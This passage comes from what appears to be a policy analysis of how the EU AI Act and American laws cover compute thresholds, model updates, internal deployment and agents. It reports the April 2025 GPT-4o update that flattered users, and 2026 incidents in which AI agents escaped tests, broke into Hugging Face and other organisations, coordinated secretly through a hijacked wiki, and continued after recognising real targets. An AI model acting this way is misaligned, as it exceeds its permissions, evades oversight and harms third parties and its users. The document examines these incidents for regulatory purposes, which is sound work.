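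Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs may still fall under the EU's rules, because the EU set its threshold at 10^25 in 2023. The figures are a bigger problem for SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which uses 10^26. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026 and expects the change to bring more of its own models under regulation.

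The EU threshold will have the same problem. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach the same capability. Matching a model that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would then take about 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold, while an older, weaker model that used 2 × 10^25 would remain above it. The Commission can change the number without the full legislative process. But any single threshold puts an inefficient old model and an efficient new one in the same category if they used the same amount of computing.

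Regulators could measure capability more directly, but those measures have gaps too. Kaplan discusses *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers use it to set limits on their own progress. Loss reflects what a model has learned, so it captures better algorithms as well as more computing. But reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, can make a model considerably more dangerous without changing its pretraining loss.

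### A biological model outside the category

A model can also be dangerous without being general. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 should have to comply with Article 55 but probably does not have to at present.

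They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge from ESM3's documentation, not from experiments, that the model could make four of these steps easier, including design and weaponisation. Other researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. The legal argument is firmer because it does not depend on how large the danger is.

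Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and the Act does not specify whether a model can be general within a single science. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that ESM3 qualifies, because it treats a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99 suggests the opposite, because its examples involve text, audio, images or video, while ESM3 reads and writes proteins. The criteria in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are not binding, are training above 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the data types relevant to systemic risk, but the Commission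 can use that annex only for a model that already counts as general-purpose.

The smallest version matters most because anyone can download it. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, which would be above the guidelines' threshold of 10^23, but that figure appears to be for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. By the usual estimate, training the small model on one pass through the 771 billion tokens they report would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. If so, the freely available version fails the computing test as well as the language test.

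Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret generality more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. This is the quickest remedy, though EvolutionaryScale could reasonably object that a protein model is not what most people mean by general-purpose. They also suggest amending Article 51 to let the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general. That would take new legislation, but it fits the problem better because specialised models can be dangerous too. ESM3 has a clear purpose, designing proteins, that Annex III does not list. The drug-discovery model that produced 40,000 possible chemical weapons was also a specialised tool.

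## 2025: when a model is placed on the market, and when an update makes it a different one

An ordinary manufacturer's duties begin when it places a finished product on the market, and they begin again if somebody substantially modifies the product. Both moments are harder to identify for a general-purpose model. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy of it, and the developer may alter it every few weeks without changing its name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, two weeks before the rules for these models took effect, address both problems. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

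### Which acts place a model on the market

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. In some of the Commission's examples, the provider hands over a copy, such as by uploading the model to a public repository or installing it on a customer's own servers. In others, it provides only access, through a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The provider can also build the model into a chatbot on a website or an app in an app store. The Commission's list also includes some models that a company uses only in its own processes.

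Under ordinary product law, each unit has its own date of placement on the market, but a model behind an API has no units. The provider places it on the market once, when the first EU customer gets access, and a customer who signs up a year later is legally using the same model.

A company that builds an app on its own model has two sets of duties, one for the model and one for the system. Supply chains that begin outside the EU are more complicated. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into an app and offers it in France. The American developer is then the provider of a model on the EU market, although it never dealt with anyone in Europe. It can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU when it supplies the model. The Brazilian company then becomes the model's provider and has to document the training that the American developer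 carried out.

### One model from pre-training onwards

Developers often derive models from other models. They compress them, merge two into one, or train a small model to imitate a large one (*distillation*). The Commission concluded that nobody could draw clear lines between the results, so it reads the word "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which builds its general abilities. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle, so an update by the provider never creates a new model.

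This reading extends the provider's duties well past release. The provider must keep its documentation current and apply its copyright policy to any new training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk throughout the model's lifecycle.

Because later training counts towards the threshold of 10^25 operations, an update can push a model over it. The model in the earlier calculation, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. If its developer uses another 4 × 10^24 to improve it after release, the total reaches 1.03 × 10^25, and the law presumes that a model already on sale has high-impact capabilities. The developer has to watch for this and notify the Commission. It may leave out the computing used for safety tests and failed experiments. It may also leave out the computing used to train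 a larger model from which this one learned, so a distilled model can be more capable than its figure suggests.

The broad reading helps providers in one respect. The Act gives them until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this extension to a model's whole lifecycle. A developer that released a model in 2024 and retrained it heavily in 2026 therefore keeps the later deadline, while a competitor that released a newly pre-trained model in 2026 has to comply at once, even if the two models behave alike.

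### The one-third rule for outside modifiers

Many companies download somebody else's model and train it further, for example on medical or legal text. Engineers call this *fine-tuning*. If every such company became the provider of a new model, thousands of small firms would have to write documentation for models they had barely changed. The Commission therefore treats an outside modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change it uses computing power:

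training operations for the modification > ⅓ × training operations for the original model

For the model with 70 billion parameters, the threshold is a third of 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 2.1 × 10^24. If a company trains all of the model's parameters on another 4.9 trillion tokens, the usual estimate is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (4.9 × 10^12), or about 2.06 × 10^24 operations, and the company does not become a provider. If it uses 5.1 trillion tokens, the estimate rises to 2.14 × 10^24 and it becomes a provider. It must then document its modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but only for what it added. The two cases differ by 4%, which is within the 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts in estimates of training compute.

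The number of parameters is the same on both sides of this comparison and cancels out, so the test is whether the company added more than a third as much text as the original developer used. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more computing than training a small one, so companies modifying large models would have reached a fixed threshold first.

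Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For the model in the example, the lower figure corresponds to 79 billion tokens. A company that added 100 billion tokens would therefore become a provider if it could not estimate the original compute, but would be far below the threshold if it could. Whether a small firm has a provider's duties can thus depend on how much the original developer discloses.

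The modifier has more obligations when the original model poses systemic risk. The law then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the requirements of Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the risk. That is sensible, but the original provider may be unable to foresee the effects of small modifications either.

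Computing power measures the amount of training but shows very little about what the model learned. A company that trains the model on 5.1 trillion tokens of ordinary Finnish text becomes a provider, though the result may be much the same model, only better at Finnish. Another company might train the model on 10,000 short examples of answering requests that it used to refuse. At 500 tokens each, that takes about 2.1 × 10^18 operations, a millionth of the threshold for becoming a provider. The EU's code of practice for these models addresses such changes by requiring safeguards that withstand "fine-tuning attacks".

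The rule still has practical merits. A firm can check whether it will cross the threshold before it starts training, whereas a test based on behaviour would have left every small modifier unsure of its status. The criterion is also only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a small modification had changed a model significantly. The Commission expects few companies to cross the threshold for now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

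### Planned and unplanned changes to high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, Article 3(23) of the 2024 Act defines a change after sale as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. For systems that keep learning after release, the same article exempts changes the provider has described in advance, as the Commission proposed in 2021.

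The provider of a CV-ranking program that keeps learning from new applications could use this exemption. It could describe how the program will learn and set limits on its accuracy and on the difference in error rates between men and women. Changes within those limits would need no new assessment. If the provider later had the program score video interviews as well, it would have to assess the program again. Repairing a broken button would not require a new assessment, even if the repair was unplanned, because it affects neither compliance nor purpose. An employer that substantially modified the program would become its provider under Article 25, however little computing power it used.

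The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, so providers have hardly any experience with this test. The Act also leaves open how general a plan may be. A provider that wrote only that it would "periodically improve" its program could claim to have planned almost any change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between anticipated adaptation and substantial modification as one of the main compliance problems for agents, whose behaviour can drift during use.

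The United States has a more developed version of the same idea for medical software. In December 2022 Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve *predetermined change control plans*, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes each intended modification, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

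For example, the plan for a program that flags suspected bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, provided the program still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a set of scans it has never seen. The manufacturer can set this pass mark years ahead because the program's task will not change and specialists can establish whether a scan shows a bleed.

An FDA reviewer examines the American plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, but the European plan often gets no outside review. Under the AI Act, a notified body would examine the planned changes to AI in an infusion pump, but the provider of the CV program assesses itself, so no outsider has to approve its plan. Both schemes are also designed for products with a stable purpose, against which somebody can measure each new version. People use a chat assistant for homework, legal questions and consolation,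 so there is no single standard for judging whether a new version is acceptable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One update to ChatGPT shows how differently these rules work. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

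By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The trouble came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version did well in the company's standard evaluations, and a small trial mostly suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery, and OpenAI released it. The company did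 not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The AI Act's model rules did not yet apply when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and has until August 2027 to make it comply. Had the rules applied, the updated GPT-4o would have counted as the same model, like the versions that followed OpenAI's other updates. OpenAI would have had to revise its documentation, and any duty to assess the update would have come from the rules on systemic risk.

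An outside company that had made the same changes would almost certainly not have become a provider. OpenAI has not published how much computing the update took, but training of this kind usually takes far less than a third of the original amount. OpenAI's first repair required no training, because it only changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly.

The test for high-risk systems could have covered a product built on the same model as ChatGPT, such as a program for grading exams, though not ChatGPT itself as a general assistant. If the update made the program more generous to pupils who praised their own essays, it would grade less accurately and would need a new conformity assessment unless its provider had planned for the change. But the provider would first have to learn that the model had changed, and OpenAI admits that its release notes contained too little information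 about its changes.

A predetermined plan would have helped only if it included the right test. If OpenAI had written one in 2024 that allowed personality changes as long as the new version passed the standard evaluations and trial users liked it, the April update would have met both conditions.

### The Code of Practice's continuing duties

Independent experts completed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, eight days before the guidelines. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and sets out ten commitments, which cover the process from identifying risks to reporting serious incidents. Under these commitments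 it hardly matters whether an update creates a new model, because the provider has to keep checking that the existing model's risks are acceptable.

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document that explains how the company assesses risks and which protections it will add as its models become more capable. It must review the framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. A serious incident or a change in how the company develops its models can require an earlier review.

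For each model, the signatory also gives the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the day of release. In it, the signatory must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Like a change control plan, the report sets out limits in advance, but a signatory that stays within them must still monitor the model.

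The provider monitors the model for as long as it is available. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a set amount of further training or before more people get access. After release, it gathers information from sources such as user feedback, incident forms and public forums. In most cases it must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If the model contributes to serious harm to somebody's health, the provider must report it within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement.

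The provider must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer and a change in how people use the model. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must complete a full risk assessment before releasing that change, though it can reuse earlier work that still holds. It also sends the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

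Signatories can reduce this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must pose no materially different dangers, score at most slightly higher on the relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The reference model will usually have gone through the full assessment, but a model released before the Code was published can also serve as one unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

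These duties suit changeable software much better than a single assessment before sale does, but they might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. Signatories must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code defines the last as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A model that flatters people because they rewarded flattery does not fit that definition well. But the Code's longer list of possible risks includes public mental health, so OpenAI would have had to consider that risk.

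OpenAI would then have needed a reason, before release, to think that the model's tendencies had changed materially. Its testers' unease was some evidence that they had, but its evaluations and user trial suggested otherwise. A signatory could have decided in good faith that no full assessment was necessary. The Code would have had more effect afterwards, because a company that has withdrawn one update for flattery has good reason to test the next one for it. OpenAI promised such tests, and said it would treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a release.

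The Code also addresses who makes such decisions. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for managing, monitoring and overseeing systemic risk, and for independently checking that the process works. A large company can comply in part by giving the monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. That executive might have given more weight to the testers' doubts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and offers providers a detailed checklist.

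### Changes that nobody has to assess

Under the Code, the provider judges whether a change is material. The AI Office can question that judgement only once it knows about the change, and the six-monthly report may arrive long after an update has reached the public. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

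The Commission started by asking OpenAI and Anthropic, in November 2026, for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Updates are a good reason to build it, because an outsider who cannot compare the old version with the new one has little basis for disputing a provider's claim that a change was minor.

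The Commission has not explained whether or how to add up the computing used when several companies modify a model one after another. If four companies each add a quarter of the computing used to train the original, together they have added as much as the original training used, but none of them has crossed the guidelines' one-third threshold.

Providers of models below the systemic-risk threshold have to keep their documentation up to date, but the model rules do not require them to test whether an update has changed how the model treats people. A provider with a smaller model and several million users could repeat OpenAI's mistake without breaching any duty to test for it, unless the Commission had designated the model as a systemic risk because of its reach.

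## 2025 and 2026: models used inside the company, and rules that attach to the developer

Most product laws exclude a machine that never leaves its maker's factory. This usually makes sense, because the machine mainly endangers the maker's own workers, whom workplace safety law protects. An AI model that only its developer uses can affect many more people. It may write code for products the developer sells, and if it reaches the internet, it can interfere with other companies' computers.

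Developers often use a model for months before they release it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment differs from development because the system is already doing useful work. The internal system may also be riskier than the version customers get, because the developer may leave out safeguards if it trusts its employees, and may let the system change code or start training runs. If the system helps to design its successor, decisions that no outsider can examine shape what the public gets later. A legal duty that begins at the first sale comes too late to address these risks, and never applies if the developer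 keeps the model for itself.

### Whether internal use brings a model under the AI Act

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. Pistillo finds four ways that internal use could fall within Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope.

The most direct argument relies on the term "putting into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives a new coding agent to engineers in its Dublin office appears to meet that definition.

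Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing on the market, which requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity" but not a sale. The EU regulation on goods linked to deforestation defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also support counting internal use, since their examples include some models that a company uses only in its own processes. But Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

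The remaining two routes depend on who uses the system and where. A company whose European staff use it is a deployer located in the Union. If a company runs the system in California and sends the results to colleagues in Europe, those colleagues use the system's output in the Union.

These last two routes achieve less than they seem to because they cover AI systems, and the Act imposes few duties on a system unless it is high-risk. A coding agent usually is not. The duties to test for dangerous capabilities and reduce systemic risk fall on providers of general-purpose models. Those duties depend on whether internal use places the *model* on the market.

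A developer has good grounds for saying that the EU AI Act does not cover a general-purpose model used only inside the company. Article 2(1) applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. For AI systems, it also applies to companies that put them into service, but it does not mention this for models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

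Pistillo's best answer is recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when a provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Almost any model useful to a company's staff will be part of a system. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but exempt those built on the most capable ones.

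The same recital contains an exception that Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The obligations on model providers do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings might qualify, but one that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot probably would not, because the chatbot depends on it. Research on a future model is harder to classify because there may be no product yet. However, the recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which appears to rule out the exception for the most powerful models.

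### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might invoke it for a model that automates AI research. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, because a general-purpose model that employees also use for ordinary programming has more than one purpose, and because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which the Act covers once the system is in service.

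The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, while product-oriented research includes work such as scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while using a large model to build its commercial successor would be product-oriented. A court might prefer a comparison with the GDPR, which is closer to AI than chemicals law is. Its concept of scientific research is broad and includes technological development and privately funded work.

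Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places an AI system or model on the market or puts a system into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when staff start using the system for real work. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, such as testing a recruitment program with an actual employer.

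The case for coverage is stronger for a model that European staff already use, because the Act expressly mentions own use and recital 97 links the system to the model inside it. That case is not conclusive, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and Article 2(1) still makes market placement the condition for model duties. Coverage also depends on geography, so a developer that uses a model only in California and sends none of its output to Europe has put nothing into service in the Union. The case against coverage is stronger for a model still in testing, because Article 2(8) is binding and exempts testing.

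### Gaps in European and American rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules with three American texts from 2025: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that all four cover internal deployment unclearly or incompletely. In the EU, nobody has tested the boundary between exempt research and regulated use. SB 53 and RAISE explicitly mention models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Under the federal bill, the government could enforce the rules only after a developer released a system to outsiders.

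The four texts also handle continual change poorly. Companies release public models at intervals because customers want stable versions, but they can change an internal model every day. The EU's Code of Practice leaves the developer to judge which changes are material. The two state laws require quarterly summaries on internal use and a yearly review of the developer's safety framework, but do not specify which changes in between call for a new disclosure.

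Regulators also have trouble finding out which internal systems exist. Officials can learn about a public model from complaints, independent tests and press coverage, but they know only what the developer tells them about an internal one. Nuclear inspectors in the United States work inside the plants, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing a drug on people. The federal bill would let officials demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. RAISE requires developers to register, but not to list their internal systems.

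Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to assumptions inherited from product regulation: that development ends before use begins, that risk comes from outside users, and that duties start when a product enters the market. Lawmakers could fix the scope of the rules with clearer drafting, but that would not be enough to give regulators reliable information, because neither state law provides for independent verification of what developers report.

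### The safety incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for answers to an internal cybersecurity test they were taking. The agents had escaped their closed test environment and coordinated with one another without permission.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release. In July, OpenAI had described the model as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data to a public page. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported that Sol's public release was scheduled for 9 July. Agents first gained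 access to Hugging Face accounts on 10 July. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* describes Sol as a released product, available in Europe.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had each gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognised that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The third, a research model, stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

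| Model | Incident | On the EU market at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | Hugging Face, July 2026 | No; OpenAI did not intend to release it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Very probably, though only for a few days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | First Anthropic incident | Uncertain; Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April but gives no exact dates |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Second Anthropic incident | Uncertain; Anthropic limited access to vetted partners |
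| Anthropic's research model | Third Anthropic incident | No; Anthropic describes it as an internal test model |

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a model has been placed on the market, as with Mythos 5. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, the company restricted it to vetted users and offered a related model, Fable 5, for general use, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes. Under the Commission's guidelines, giving a single European partner commercial access could be enough to place Mythos 5 on the market. In September, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

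Two earlier OpenAI incidents raise the same difficulty. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the company did file one about a dormant wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to exchange messages. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release, but that does not establish which models were involved in either incident.

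### The Commission's questions and the limits of its powers

By the end of August the AI Office had used its new powers to request information from more than 30 providers. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Uuk writes that the Commission's further questions in November also covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

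Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told the broadcaster Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that an agent which escapes a test has hardly been "put into service". A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

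The comparison is a good argument for giving a regulator this power, but it does not show that the Act does so. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it, and nobody supplied OpenAI's research model to Hugging Face. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has also said providers' duties run from the start of pre-training until a model's retirement. That covers the whole life of a model that falls under the Act at some point, but it does not explain how the Act would cover a model that never reaches the market.

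The Commission has a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol. Once Sol was on the market, OpenAI's duty to manage the model's systemic risks extended to internal tests. The research model might come under the same duties if OpenAI had built it from the same pre-training run as a released model, because the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as one model.

Experts also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a model is placed on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. If the same intrusion had happened two weeks earlier, or without Sol, the Commission would have had a much weaker case.

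Its strongest sanctions are also suited to products, since withdrawing a model from the market has no effect on a model that was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that even when a model has been released, the provider can say that it has shut the model down and now uses another.

In July, OpenAI also described problems with an unreleased model that its staff were using rather than testing. It had taken the system offline for more tests, although this slowed its own work, according to employees' posts quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. Pistillo's argument fits this case much better than the Hugging Face intrusion, provided some of the staff were in Europe.

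### Rules that attach to the developer

Entity-based rules avoid much of this dispute because they regulate the company, whether or not it has sold a particular model. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the case for them in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would identify the largest frontier developers by a feature of the business, such as annual spending on AI research and development. A high spending threshold would spare start-ups the cost of compliance. They argue that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to risk, and that many risks depend on how the whole company behaves, including how well it protects its secrets and supervises the models its staff use.

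SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets developers' duties according to the computation used to train their models and their revenue. A *frontier developer* is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

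Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow SB 53 closely, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. It takes effect in January 2027. Kwon and Casper note that, unlike SB 53, the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, requires them to register, and does not protect whistleblowers. Illinois goes further in one respect by naming development itself as a trigger for obligations, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), though the main disclosure duties there and in California still begin at deployment.

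SB 53's coverage of the Hugging Face intrusion would depend on whether OpenAI's model took more than 10^26 operations to train and whether the intrusion was a critical safety incident. OpenAI's plans to sell the model would not matter. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that cause death or injury, but it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. An intrusion that only exposes data might not qualify.

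A threshold based on company size can also miss small developers of capable systems. Suppose a laboratory with 50 employees raises $2 billion from investors, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. It has no revenue, so SB 53 would not require it to publish a safety framework or send summaries about internal use, though it would still have to report critical incidents. The revenue test thus reintroduces some of the product framing's dependence on sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover this laboratory, but not a small firm that spent little to make someone else's open model more dangerous.

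Members of Congress have proposed both kinds of trigger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That check would come earlier than the EU's recall powers, but a requirement tied to release does not by itself cover a model that the company does not release.

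The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models the public never sees. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could include an intrusion during a test. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

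## 2025 and 2026: agents whose risks depend on tools and surroundings

The Claude models in Anthropic's tests could break into real organisations only because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Agents in ordinary use also become more or less dangerous when somebody changes what they can access. An agent that only answers questions about invoices can at worst give a wrong answer. If its owner connects it to a bank account, it can pay a fraudster, and if they connect it to a code repository, it can break software that other people rely on. Neither change involves training, so the Commission's one-third rule for modified models does not apply.

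Customers often set an agent's limits after the sale, by choosing its tools and permissions, whereas the maker of an infusion pump builds in its limits before the sale.

### An office shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic gave the agent, nicknamed Claudius, a web search tool, a way to keep notes, control over prices and access to Slack, the chat service where employees placed orders. Claudius could also write to a wholesaler and to the people who restocked the shelves, though Andon Labs filled both roles.

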